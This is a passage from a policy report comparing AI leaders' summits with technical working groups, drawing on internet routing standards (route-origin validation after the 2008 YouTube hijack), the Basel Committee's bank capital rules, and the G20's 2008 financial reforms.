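# Technical working groups and leaders' summits as venues for cooperation on AI risk

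## The two kinds of meeting and how to compare their results

Governments that want to limit the dangers of a technology cooperate at two levels. Presidents and prime ministers meet in public, usually for a day or two, and issue a declaration. Officials, regulators, scientists and engineers meet more often, with little publicity, and write rules, tests and procedures. Banking and the internet have had both kinds of meeting for decades. Summits on artificial intelligence (AI) began in 2023, and a network of government testing bodies followed in 2024. People who work on AI policy disagree about which level does more for safety, and some have more hope for the technical meetings.

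Two events in 2026 show how much more visible leaders' summits are than technical working groups. In February, India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published during the event by the London think tank Chatham House, reported that Indian officials expected 250,000 people. A government page, NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, later put attendance at about 600,000. In July, the ten members of NAAIMES, a network few outsiders have heard of, published *Best Practice* (2026), a guide to testing language models with automatic scoring. Among other things, it advises testers to check the automatic scores against human judgement on a representative sample, though they may not do so.

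### Three levels, one system

A leaders' summit is a meeting of heads of state or government, usually ending in a public declaration. A ministerial meeting brings together the ministers for one subject, such as finance or digital affairs, often in the months before a summit. A technical working group is a standing or temporary group of officials, regulators, scientists or engineers that drafts, tests or applies specific measures. A higher-level body directs a lower one through a mandate, which sets out what the lower body must produce and by when.

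The G7 completed one such chain in 2023. Its members are seven rich democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union also takes part. At Hiroshima in May, the leaders told their ministers to set up a process on generative AI, which produces text and images, "through a G7 working group" (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting*, 2023). The group supplied material to the secretariat of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which wrote a report on risks and opportunities. On 7 September the ministers met by video for one hour, reviewed the group's discussions and agreed on the outline of a code of conduct for AI developers. On 30 October the leaders welcomed the finished code and told ministers to complete the wider framework around it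 by the end of the year (G7 leaders, 2023). The ministers endorsed that framework on 1 December (G7 ministers, 2023).

The G7 leaders were involved twice, and both times they set a deadline. The substance came from officials below them and partly from outside the G7. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) traces the code back to voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from the main AI companies.

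The G20, which adds large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil, has made the same arrangement permanent. Its leaders have met since 2008, and it has no standing secretariat, according to *The G20* by SAIIA, a South African research institute. One member holds the presidency each year. Finance ministers and central bank governors lead one track of work, and the leaders' personal envoys, known as sherpas, lead the other. Both tracks have working groups of ministry officials. President Trump is due to host the next leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, the South Asian Herald reported.

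On the technical side, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is an open association of engineers that writes many of the standards computers use to exchange data over the internet. A standard here is a written specification exact enough that someone can check whether a product, firm or state meets it. Kerry and colleagues describe the internet's rule-makers as a loose collection of organisations with limited state involvement. The Basel Committee consists of central banks and bank supervisors, and its charter (2018) calls it the primary global standard setter for the regulation of banks' soundness. Its decisions have no legal force, so it relies on its members to honour them. Rules like these, which members say they will follow but which do not bind states in law, are called soft law. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) covers all of finance, and the *FSB Charter* (2012) gives it the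 job of coordinating national financial authorities and the bodies that set standards for them.

The counterparts in AI are newer. The AI summit series began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, the first of the four held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, hereafter "the Network") works alongside the summits and published the July guide. It links AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States founded it in November 2024. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. CADE's *International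 network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* presents the change as a turn towards the science of measurement, with Britain as coordinator.

Chatham House argues that since 2023 the AI summits have taken in so many countries, companies and agendas that they can no longer move governance forward. It says solutions will have to come from smaller expert or regional gatherings, which big meetings can scale up later. The Stimson Center's *G20 2026* proposes something similar for the G20, with most of the work done in the finance track and the leaders' summit as a "symbolic capstone". Its evidence is that in 2020 the G7's finance officials held dozens of low-profile meetings on the Covid crisis while the press followed a quarrel among leaders over who would attend a summit. Those meetings show effort, but neither piece shows that a small group's output changed what anyone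 did. Chatham House also warns that many efforts will fail without the US and China, which applies to small groups as much as to large ones.

### Four questions about any measure

The same four questions apply to a summit promise and to an engineering standard. Is the text specific enough to check? Did anyone put it into practice? Has it lasted? Did it change behaviour?

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) is the most useful guide to specificity. It separates three properties of an international rule: whether it is legally binding, how precisely it defines the required conduct, and whether a third party has the authority to interpret and apply it. These can vary independently. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer bound its parties but was mostly general, while the 1987 Montreal Protocol set precise rules. The paper's rough classification ranks both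 technical standards and the G7 low on legal force and third-party authority, but ranks standards high on precision and the G7 low. Since hardly anything that either kind of AI meeting produces is law, precision is the property worth comparing.

Implementation means putting an agreement into practice. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, lists passing laws, issuing regulations, creating institutions and enforcing rules. For internet protocols and AI, implementation also includes changing software and company procedures. A state can comply with an agreement without doing any of this. For example, when the Soviet economy collapsed, pollution fell along with output, and the successor states were in perfect compliance with many environmental treaties.

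A measure counts as durable if people still use it after five years, or after a change of government in one of the main participating countries. A newer measure that hasn't been through such a change is "not yet tested", which doesn't count against it. Nothing that came out of the AI summits will be five years old before November 2028, so for AI this report has to rely mostly on the change-of-government test. That test is weaker, since a new administration may leave a rule in place simply because keeping it takes no effort.

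Depth is the hardest to judge. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines a treaty's depth as the difference between what it requires of states and what they would have done without it. Here, depth means how differently the parties acted because of the agreement, which Raustiala calls effectiveness, because that matters more for safety than what the text requires.

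Raustiala uses whaling quotas and speed limits to show that compliance with a rule can differ from its effect. For most of their history, the international whaling agreements set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch. Official figures, some of which the Soviet Union had falsified, showed nearly perfect compliance, but the quotas changed almost nothing. Most drivers exceed speed limits but still drive more slowly than they otherwise would. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a duty to drive reasonably, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles per hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent in the first months, though most of the fast drivers came from other states.

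In Montana, one can at least compare before and after. For most international agreements, one has to estimate what would have happened without them. Downs and colleagues suggest using either the situation on the day of signature or an extension of the trend that led up to it, and admit that both estimates are crude. These estimates are cruder still for AI, where a company's practice can change within months.

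The four answers can differ for the same measure. Suppose six governments agree that any company whose AI model is stolen must tell a national office within 72 hours. The text is specific, since applying it requires only a definition of theft and a way to measure the time. Four of the governments write the rule into law and two do not, so implementation is partial. Six years and several elections later, the four laws are still in force, so the measure is durable. But if insurers had always made companies report a theft within a day, the measure has changed nobody's behaviour and its depth is zero.

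Suppose instead that companies used to keep thefts to themselves, and that under the new rule they typically report them after ten days. Nearly all of them miss the deadline, but the offices now learn of thefts they would never have heard about. The measure is deep because it has changed what companies do, even though compliance is very poor. If a new government repeals it after two years, it will not have lasted, but it will have done some good while in force.

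Suppose instead that the six leaders leave out the 72-hour deadline and declare that companies should share information on security incidents "in a timely manner", which no inspector could check. One minister then cites the declaration to a finance ministry that has twice refused to pay for a reporting office, and gets the money. The declaration fails on precision, but it got the office funded.

### Two traps

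Even with the right questions, counting successes would be misleading, because summits and working groups get different problems. Downs and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a school-board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75 per cent has hurt her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts at home and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, hears few mistakes in either place, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces, playing Haydn instead of Mahler. Governments similarly choose which agreements to make, and they rarely work hard on a text that they expect to break.

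Downs and colleagues illustrate the point with a model in which two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more by cheating while the other cuts, and the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit as the cuts get deeper. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if cheating brings two rounds of retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent. They were responding to a "managerial" school, led by the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, which saw that states mostly keep their agreements with little enforcement and inferred that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues agree that states mostly comply, but argue that this is because states have mostly promised what they would have done anyway.

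That argument concerns agreements that each party would rather cheat on, but much technical work is different. An engineer who departs from the common format for internet traffic ends up with a computer that cannot communicate with the others. Abbott and colleagues call such rules coordination standards, which people have reason to follow as long as they expect others to. AI involves both kinds of problem, and Kerry and colleagues caution that it raises a much broader set of policy issues than making digital systems work together. Summits also tend to inherit issues that officials could not settle. So working groups would probably have the better record even if the two venues were equally effective. Better evidence comes from cases in which a technical group took on a real conflict of interest, such as the Basel Committee's rules on how much capital banks must hold.

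A comparison can also mislead by giving technical bodies all the credit for their work, since several of them owe their existence to a summit. Kerry and colleagues trace the AI safety institutes, and the network that joins them, to the Bletchley Park summit. The Financial Stability Board's *History of the FSB* dates the board to April 2009. It records that G20 leaders endorsed the board's charter at Pittsburgh that September and called at Cannes in 2011 for it to have more capacity and resources. Counting the FSB's work as a success for low-profile groups, and the G20's declarations as talk, leaves out what the leaders contributed.

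Working groups can also deserve credit for a summit's results. The New Delhi declaration acknowledges the work of seven thematic working groups, according to ANI's news-agency report *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with landmark global declarations* (2026). It therefore makes more sense to follow a measure from first draft to daily use than to score meetings, and to ask at each step what would have happened without that meeting. Some of the FSB's coordination would have carried on regardless, because the FSB replaced an existing Financial Stability Forum. The AI safety institutes are harder to judge. Britain already had a government taskforce on frontier AI before Bletchley, so a British testing body might well have appeared anyway, but it is much less clear that nine partners would have joined it.

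## How technical groups write rules: internet standards and bank capital

The IETF has published thousands of specifications, and the Basel Committee has produced three generations of rules on bank capital. Both publish their procedures, so one can follow a rule from its first draft to the day a router or a bank applies it. Two of their safety rules are unusually well documented. The IETF's is a check that stops networks from announcing internet addresses that belong to somebody else, and the Basel Committee's is the minimum amount of its own money that a bank must have to absorb losses.

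### From a draft to a published standard

An internet standard starts as an Internet-Draft, which anyone may post in the public directory of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). A draft lapses after six months unless its author replaces it. Drafts that attract interest usually go to a working group, which the IETF's managers set up for one topic. Participants revise the text until the group's chair judges that they agree, and the group makes its final decisions on a public mailing list. It then recommends the text to the Internet Engineering Steering Group, which consists of the IETF's chair and area managers. They review its quality and issue a last call, a period of at least two weeks in which anyone can still object. If the steering group approves the text, it becomes an RFC (short for "request for comments"), part of a series that engineers began in 1969.

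Bradner (1996), in *The Internet Standards Process*, set out this sequence. A redraft of the same title by Salz and Bradner (2026) incorporates the later amendments and is going through the same process. In July 2026, the IETF's page on *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* listed version 11 as in last call in its own working group. Nobody has to use the standards this process produces. Salz and Bradner describe the internet as a collaboration of independent networks that rests on "voluntary adherence" to open protocols.

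The IETF developed its habits while competing with a network design that governments preferred. In the 1980s each big computer maker sold its own kind of network, and customers who bought a maker's mainframe had to buy its printers too. The International Organization for Standardization set out to replace these networks with a common design, Open Systems Interconnection, and many governments adopted it as their purchasing policy. In *Running Code* (2021), the internet engineer Geoff Huston recalls how the committees of that era settled disputes. When one camp wanted data units of 32 bytes and another wanted 64, they chose 48, and a 5-byte header brought the total to 53. Public agencies committed to the official design, then had their suppliers help them write excuses for buying the internet's protocols, which worked and were almost free.

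In 1992 the IETF's architecture board recommended building the next stage of the internet on part of the official design. Participants revolted, reversed the decision and reorganised the IETF. At that July's meeting, David Clark of MIT said the engineers rejected "kings, presidents, and voting" and believed in "rough consensus and running code".

### Why a chair may not count votes

Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains what rough consensus requires. The chair must check whether any technical objections remain unanswered. The group can answer an objection by changing the text, or by explaining why the problem does not matter or is not worth fixing. If the objector is still unhappy after a real answer, the group can go ahead with rough consensus. If nobody has answered the objection, there is no consensus, however many people support the draft.

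Resnick describes a case in which a hundred participants want to publish a protocol and five point out that it will congest the network and has no mechanism for backing off. If nobody answers the five, the chair must not proceed, even after a hundred messages in favour.

In the other case, all but one of half a dozen experts settle on a well-tried algorithm. The dissenter prefers a more elegant method that runs especially well on their own hardware. The others explain that the known algorithm is good enough and less risky. The dissenter then recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues, including some from sales and marketing, to write in support of the elegant method. The chair asks each of them for a new argument and receives none. The chair may then declare rough consensus for the draft, with five people in favor and a hundred against.

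The IETF does not decide by vote, partly because it has no members, only participants, and nobody could say who would have a vote. But Resnick's main argument is that voting would produce worse standards. Participants would recruit supporters instead of answering each other, and a flaw that only one person had noticed would go into the standard. Bargaining does similar harm, because when two participants each drop an objection in exchange for the other doing the same, both flaws stay in the text. Negotiators of a summit declaration do not work under the IETF's rules, and may count it a success when a disputed sentence becomes vague enough for everyone to accept.

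A chair who wants to gauge opinion in the room can ask people to hum for or against a proposal. The hum shows where to start the discussion, and Resnick says some chairs have flipped a coin for the same purpose. He wrote the guide because chairs had started treating hums as anonymous votes and letting majorities decide. The method depends heavily on the chair's technical judgement, so anyone can appeal, and a technical error is always a valid ground. The method can also be slow when two large camps want opposite things.

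The "running code" half of Clark's slogan has weakened more. Under the old rules, a specification could not reach the second of three levels until two independent teams had written software from it and the two programs worked together. The IETF abolished that level in 2011. Salz and Bradner's text requires two working implementations, and widespread use, only for the top level, Internet Standard. A specification can become a Proposed Standard, the lowest level, without any software, though the steering group may require some when the specification affects the internet's core protocols.

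Few specifications advance beyond Proposed Standard. Huston counted 4,832 standards-track RFCs in August 2021, of which 3,806 were still Proposed Standards and only 122, or 2.5 per cent, belonged to full Internet Standards. He thinks this is more likely because engineers see no practical difference between the ranks and don't bother with promotion than because quality has fallen. Some groups still test by custom. The group that maintains the internet's routing protocol commonly asks for reports of working software before it lets a draft advance. But some makers of software for the domain name system, which turns names into addresses, refuse to write code until the RFC is published.

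### A rule against false routes

The internet joins some 88,000 separate networks, run by telephone companies, universities, cloud firms and others. Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses they can reach through it, and the neighbours pass the announcements on. The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which carries these announcements, has no built-in way to check whether a network has any right to the addresses it announces. When two announcements cover the same address, routers follow the one for the smaller block, because it is more specific.

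On 24 February 2008 Pakistan Telecom misconfigured a router and announced a block of 256 addresses that belonged to YouTube. YouTube was announcing a block of 1,024 that contained them. *YouTube Hijacking*, a reconstruction by Europe's internet address registry, RIPE NCC, shows that one of Pakistan Telecom's providers, PCCW Global, forwarded the false route to the rest of the internet. Routers everywhere preferred the smaller block, and YouTube was unreachable for about an hour.

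IETF engineers worked out a defence and published it in 2012 and 2013. The holder of a block of addresses publishes, through the regional address registries, a signed record of which network may announce the block and the smallest piece of it that network may announce. Participating networks download these records and compare every incoming route with them, a check called route-origin validation. A route that matches a record is valid. If a record covers the addresses but the route has the wrong network or too small a block, the route is invalid and the router drops it. If no record covers the addresses, the route's status is unknown and the router accepts it as before.

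If the system had existed in 2008, YouTube could have signed a record authorising only its own network, number 36561, to announce the block of 1,024 addresses, and no smaller part of it. Pakistan Telecom's announcement would have failed the check because it came from network 17557 and because it covered only 256 addresses. A router making the check would have rejected it and kept using YouTube's route. Even if only PCCW Global had made the check, the false route would probably not have spread beyond networks close to Pakistan Telecom.

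This rule is specific enough for a machine to apply, and it has lasted for more than a decade. Networks have put one half of it into practice more than the other.

Signing has gone well. The Internet Society's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* reports that in May 2024 records covered a majority of routes under IPv4, the older of the two address systems, for the first time. By 26 July 2026 they covered 67.16 per cent of all routes, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026), which cites the network operator Hurricane Electric. China lagged far behind until this spring. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that Chinese coverage rose from 4 to 81 per cent between April and July 2026, after the national registry published records in bulk for the main telephone companies.

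Far fewer networks act on the records. *Routing security in APAC* (2026), from the Asia-Pacific address registry APNIC, found in February 2026 that 26.6 per cent of its measurement points were behind networks that drop invalid routes. The share was 61.3 per cent in the North American registry's region and 13.2 per cent in the Asia-Pacific.

*RoVista+* (Chung 2026) instead counted the networks protected from false route announcements. The team announced a block of its own addresses, then sent a test record to one validation server at a time, which made the announcement look false to any network relying on that server. If a network stopped answering, something was filtering the route. Of 21,827 networks tested, 2,942 (about 13 per cent) were protected, but only 1,127 (5 per cent) did the filtering themselves. The other protected networks relied on a provider that filtered for them.

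The two surveys are consistent with each other. APNIC's share jumps whenever one large carrier starts to filter, because many measurement points lie behind it, whereas Chung counts that carrier as one network among thousands. An earlier survey by the same project, *RoVista*, found that 63.8 per cent of some 28,000 networks got some benefit from filtering somewhere on their routes, but only 12.3 per cent were fully protected.

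### Who pays for the check and who benefits

Signing a record costs an address holder little and protects its own addresses, but it carries some risk. Kentik describes how a mistake in a new record cut off all of North Korea's small internet.

A network that filters out invalid routes takes on a larger risk. The Internet Society's *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* traced more than 96 per cent of the invalid IPv4 routes in public routing tables to explainable misconfigurations. For example, a provider may legitimately announce a customer's addresses while the customer's record still names another network. An operator that drops invalid routes will therefore usually be cutting off a legitimate network, and will have to deal with the complaints. APNIC lists the fear of lost traffic among the reasons for delay, along with old provisioning systems and customers' incomplete records. Most of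 the benefit goes to distant address holders who will never know that the filter protected them. *Beyond Origin Validation* (Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues, 2026) calls this a classic collective action problem, with individual costs and collective benefits.

Filtering also doesn't reliably protect the network that does it. *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small network can be exposed even when it buys its connection from a provider that filters. The provider drops the attacker's false route, so the small network never sees it. But the small network's traffic still has to cross a third network that doesn't filter. That network has accepted the false route and hands the traffic to the attacker, while the small network's own routing table looks normal. The paper simulates the whole internet with filtering at its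 present level and puts the overall chance that such a hidden diversion would succeed at 14.1 per cent. It also cites an estimate that if 60 per cent of networks filtered, an attacker who announced a smaller block would still succeed 40 per cent of the time. Filtering isn't harmful, since the same traffic would have been at risk without it, but an operator has a weak case for the expense until most others filter too.

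Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security, a voluntary code for network operators, has not closed the gap. It encourages operators at least to check the routes their own customers announce, but Qin, Chen and colleagues (2024) report that many networks either do not fully validate routes or still pass on their customers' illegitimate ones.

Even so, the rule has had an effect, because the networks that do filter include many of the largest. According to Kentik, invalid routes now rarely spread beyond a third of the internet, compared with about half when it first analyzed this a few years ago. This is better evidence of depth than exists for most agreements, because valid and invalid routes travel over the same internet on the same day. The difference in how far they spread is therefore a fairly direct measure of the filters' effect.

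The check has known weaknesses. Chung found that a new record takes one to two hours to change what routers do, so a holder who signs one during an attack like the one on YouTube would be unprotected for much of it. The check also covers only the network named at the origin of a route, which an attacker can forge. According to Ipregistry, thieves announced a small block of Amazon's addresses in August 2022 with an Amazon network number listed as the origin. Amazon's records allowed blocks that small, so every validating router accepted the route, and the thieves stole about $235,000 from users of a cryptocurrency service.

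The IETF published a stronger remedy, BGPsec, in 2017. Every network along a route signs the route announcement, which would expose the forgery. Hardly anyone uses BGPsec. A single network on the path that hasn't adopted it strips out the signatures, so early adopters gain almost nothing. By contrast, origin validation gives an address holder some protection as soon as a few large carriers filter invalid routes. The IETF wrote both rules with comparable precision, so the difference in uptake must have another cause. Servillo and colleagues conclude that in routing, a design that networks can adopt piecemeal does better than a stronger one that every network must adopt.

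### The Basel Committee and the weighing of assets

The Basel Committee grew out of a bank failure. In June 1974 the West German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a medium-sized bank that traded heavily in foreign currencies. Other banks had already paid it German marks that day, but they never received the dollars they were owed in New York, where business had hardly begun. Citéco's *Collapse of the Herstatt Bank in Germany* records that the New York market in loans between banks came to a standstill, which nearly brought down several other institutions. Franklin National Bank in the United States collapsed the same year, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which houses the Committee, says the two failures exposed poor supervision of banks' business abroad.

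The central-bank governors of the Group of Ten industrial countries set up a committee of banking supervisors, now called the Basel Committee, at the end of 1974. It first met in February 1975 and has met three or four times a year since, according to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*. Heads of government had no part in this, and the first of the summits that became the G7 took place nine months after the Committee's first meeting. The Committee now has 45 members, all central banks and supervisory authorities, from 28 jurisdictions, according to *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (BCBS)*, a page by Poland's financial regulator, KNF.

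In 1988 the Committee agreed on a common minimum for bank capital, now known as Basel I. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that it does not have to pay back, mainly shareholders' money and retained profits. Losses on bad loans reduce capital first, so depositors are safe as long as some is left. The Committee multiplied each asset by a risk weight, so that a loan to a shipyard required more capital than a government bond, and set the minimum at 8 per cent of the weighted total.

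Take a bank with assets of 100 billion, and apply the standard weights from the Committee's 2004 revision, Basel II:

| Asset | Amount (billion) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount (billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 40 | 0% | 0 |
| Mortgages | 30 | 35% | 10.5 |
| Company loans | 30 | 100% | 30 |
| Total | 100 | | 40.5 |

For the purposes of the rule, this bank has 40.5 billion of assets.

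The 1988 weights were crude, and banks soon exploited them. Loans to sound and shaky companies carried the same weight, but shaky companies paid more interest, so a bank could take on more risk and earn more without adding capital. Supervisors also saw risk move into the categories with the lowest weights. Basel II let banks calculate the weights with their own risk models if they could satisfy their supervisors. A 2013 speech in the BIS's collection of central bankers' speeches sets out the reasons. Models could distinguish between companies, which would leave less to exploit. They also matched the way banks already measured risk, and the Committee set the resulting charges a little below the standard ones to reward banks for investing in better risk management. The speech names complexity as one side-effect, with the number of risk weights for a large bank rising from five to hundreds of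 thousands.

### Testing a draft on real banks

The Committee's nearest equivalent to running code is the quantitative impact study. After it publishes a draft, national supervisors ask banks to apply the new formulas to the loans and bonds they hold and report how much capital they would need. The Committee compares the results with current requirements and adjusts the draft. It did this several times for Basel II between 2001 and 2006, and one round included more than 300 banks. That round's results suggested that the banks' models would let total capital in the system fall. The Committee wanted it to stay roughly where it was, so the 2004 text provided for multiplying the models' output by a correction factor, which it put at 1.06.

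American regulators published their own study in 2005. It showed that under the proposed rule, total required capital at the participating banks would fall by about 15 per cent, and at half of them by a quarter or more. The regulators delayed the rule and added limits on how far requirements could drop. Testing the rule before adoption had exposed a defect, and few summit commitments are tested this way.

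An impact study is a less reliable test of a bank capital rule than trial programs are of an internet standard. When two teams write programs from the same specification, they can see whether the machines exchange data, and nobody gains by faking the result. An impact study depends on figures from the banks whose costs the rule will set, and in Basel II's case those figures came from years when few borrowers were defaulting. More importantly, a bank may change its behaviour in response to the rule, whereas a protocol works the same way after it becomes a standard. The study measures how the formula treats the loans a bank has today, so it is a poor guide to which loans the bank will make, or how it will tune its models, once lower risk weights save it money. If the bank in the table gets approval for a model that puts the average risk weight of its company loans at 50 per cent, its risk-weighted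 assets fall from 40.5 to 25.5 billion and its required capital falls by 37 per cent, even though its loans are the same.

### Did the banks capture Basel II?

The best evidence that banks did something like this comes from Germany. The Cato Institute published a summary of research that used loan records from the German central bank. Germany introduced Basel II in 2007 and let banks choose between standard weights and their own models. Supervisors approved the models portfolio by portfolio, so for a time the same bank had loans under both systems, which the researchers could compare. The models consistently predicted fewer defaults than occurred, and the gap was larger at banks that stood to save more capital. Yet the banks charged borrowers under the models higher interest, so it looks as though the loan officers knew about risks the models left out. The big banks gained most, since a model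 is expensive to build and only pays off across a large business.

Lall (2009) argues that the industry deliberately brought this about. He describes Basel II as a case of regulatory capture, in which regulated firms gain effective control over the regulator and use it to enrich themselves at society's expense. In his account, large international banks steered the drafting to their own advantage, which harmed smaller banks, banks in emerging markets and the stability of the financial system. He predicted the same outcome for the successor rules then under discussion.

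The charge of capture fits who gained, and an industry can easily get the first hearing from a closed committee of supervisors when only banks have the staff to study its drafts closely. But a shared mistake could have produced the same text. In *Making Good Financial Regulation*, a collection edited by Stefano Pagliari, the former British regulator Clive Briault weighs capture against two other explanations, political dominance and "collective intellectual failure". On the intellectual-failure account, supervisors let banks use models because nearly everyone in the field believed that a bank understood its own risks better than an outsider could. That belief was reasonable as far as it went, but it left out the bank's incentive to understate those risks. Because models are expensive, large banks would also have gained most from an honest mistake, so the German results can't settle which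 explanation is right.

Basel II may also have had little time to do harm before the crisis. It took effect in Europe only in 2007 and 2008, and the biggest American commercial banks were still under the 1988 rules when the crisis broke. Critics of risk weights blame them for part of the damage under both sets of rules, because banks could put risky loans into securities with top credit ratings and hold little capital against those securities. GlobalCapital's *Basel isn’t trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* makes this complaint. But the crisis doesn't show that the models themselves brought the banks down.

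The Committee's next accord, Basel III, counts against the stronger form of Lall's argument. The Committee published it in 2010, and G20 leaders endorsed it. Basel III raised the minimum for Tier 1 capital, which absorbs losses while a bank is still running, from 4 to 6 per cent of risk-weighted assets. It also added a leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights and requires Tier 1 capital of at least 3 per cent of total assets plus some commitments off the balance sheet.

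The bank in the table has 40.5 billion in risk-weighted assets, so the 6 per cent minimum requires 2.43 billion of capital. The leverage ratio requires 3 per cent of its 100 billion in total assets, which is 3 billion. The bank must meet the larger requirement, so the leverage ratio, the simple backstop, is the one that binds. If the bank's model halved the weight on company loans, the risk-based requirement would fall to 1.53 billion, but the bank would still need 3 billion. The leverage ratio binds whenever risk-weighted assets are less than half of total assets.

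A leverage ratio on its own would have the old fault of a flat minimum, which is that a bank can take more risk without holding more capital. This bank could sell 9.5 billion of its government bonds and lend the money to companies without needing more capital. Its risk-weighted assets would then reach 50 billion, where the two requirements are equal, and beyond that point the risk-weighted requirement would be the higher one. Each rule limits the abuse that the other allows. Comparisons of the two as predictors of bank failure also support using both, since under Basel II the risk-weighted ratio did better in quiet times and the leverage ratio did better when the danger of a crisis was high.

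The Committee later restricted the models. GlobalCapital reported on a proposal to bar banks from using them for lending to other financial firms and to the largest companies, and to limit the figures used in the remaining models. Large banks had strong reason to oppose this, and a committee they fully controlled probably would not have proposed it, though the Committee changed its mind only after a worldwide crisis.

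### What the two procedures have in common

The IETF and the Basel Committee both draft rules in small groups. An IETF mailing list may have hundreds of readers, but Resnick's example of a working group with half a dozen truly active experts is realistic. The Basel Committee has 45 member institutions. Anyone may join an IETF working group and make it answer an objection in public, whereas outsiders can only send the Basel Committee comments on a published draft.

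The people who write internet standards and bank capital rules also have to apply them. Engineers at router makers and network operators draft the routing standards that their employers will build and run, and the supervisors who agree on a capital rule then enforce it in their own countries. Someone who will have to apply a vague sentence has a strong reason to object to it in draft, which partly explains why these texts are precise enough to check. But neither group includes everyone who must act on the rules. Banks have to find the capital that supervisors require, and the IETF's engineers could specify a filter but could not give thousands of small operators a reason to turn it on.

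The groups that write internet standards and bank capital rules both test before they adopt, at least when they follow their own best practice. Working software shows that a protocol can do its job, and an impact study shows what a rule would cost if nobody reacted to it. Neither test shows whether people will adopt the rule or game it. BGPsec was not widely adopted, and the German banks gamed Basel II.

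Finally, both bodies write soft law. The IETF leaves the decision to each network, and an operator who ignores origin validation faces no penalty. Basel's members have promised to write the agreed minimum into national rules. Governments have done so at very different speeds, but once a bank's own country has acted, the bank must comply. The IETF has no such second stage. The closest equivalent in routing is when a large carrier starts to drop invalid routes, which gives some protection to the smaller networks that buy their connections from it, even if they have never heard of the standard.

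## What leaders added to financial reform in 2008 and 2009

For more than three decades after the Basel Committee first met, heads of government mostly left bank regulation to central bankers and supervisors. The 2008 financial crisis led the leaders of the G20 to meet three times between November 2008 and September 2009 and issue instructions on bank capital, credit ratings, bankers' pay and derivatives. The political scientist Eric Helleiner, in *The Limits of Incrementalism*, found it remarkable that heads of state went into such detail on a subject long left to technical officials.

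The financial reforms of 2008 and 2009 make the best case for summits. They are also unusually easy to study, because officials had published a full reform plan seven months before the leaders first met, and anyone can compare it with the leaders' texts to see what changed.

### The plan that officials had already written

The crisis began with American mortgages that borrowers often could not afford. Banks had bundled these loans into securities with high credit ratings. When borrowers defaulted, nobody could tell which banks held the losses, and in August 2007 some short-term lending markets began to freeze. That October the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors asked the Financial Stability Forum to work out what had gone wrong and recommend remedies by their April meeting.

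The Forum consisted of finance ministries, central banks and regulators from twelve jurisdictions, together with bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Basel Committee. After an early burst of activity, it published no more working-group reports on particular subjects until the crisis (Helleiner 2010). For this job it assembled senior people under Mario Draghi, then governor of the Bank of Italy. They included Timothy Geithner, then head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and the chairman of the American securities regulator.

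On 7 April 2008 the Financial Stability Forum (2008) published a report containing 67 recommendations, each with an addressee and a deadline. The Basel Committee had until July to draft guidance on liquidity, a bank's ability to pay its debts as they fall due. By the end of 2008 each of the largest global institutions was to have a college, a standing group of supervisors from the countries where it does business. In July Cornford's *The FSF's Agenda for Financial Reform* (2008) called the report the most complete multilateral statement of the reform agenda from the countries with major financial centres. By October officials were reporting their progress in the Forum's *Follow-up Report on the Implementation of the FSF's April Recommendations* (2008).

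The plan relied heavily on firms to correct themselves. It directed rating agencies to revise their own codes of conduct and "strongly" encouraged banks to disclose more about their risks. Its starting point on capital was for countries to bring in Basel II on time.

In mid-September 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and the American government had to rescue the insurance company AIG with an initial 85 billion dollars.

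### Forty-seven items from Washington

Some leaders wanted to redesign the international financial system, and Nicolas Sarkozy of France and Gordon Brown of Britain both invoked Bretton Woods, the 1944 conference that designed the post-war monetary system. The agreement that G20 leaders signed in Washington on 15 November 2008, the *Declaration of the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (2008), was more modest. It came with an action plan of 47 items, 28 of them due by 31 March 2009.

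In a rough comparison with the April report, 17 items in the leaders' plan restate one of the report's recommendations, 8 partly overlap with it and 22 have no counterpart. The boundaries are debatable, and the total varies with the method of counting. Guebert, in *The G20 Washington Summit Commitments*, found 56 commitments in the same plan. It is still clear enough that the leaders mostly repeated the officials on how to supervise a bank, and added material on who should take part in decisions and which businesses regulators should cover. All seven of the urgent items on risk management had at least a partial forerunner in April. Of the new items, eight concern the IMF, the development banks and the Forum's own membership, and others deal with tax havens, money laundering and the registration of rating agencies.

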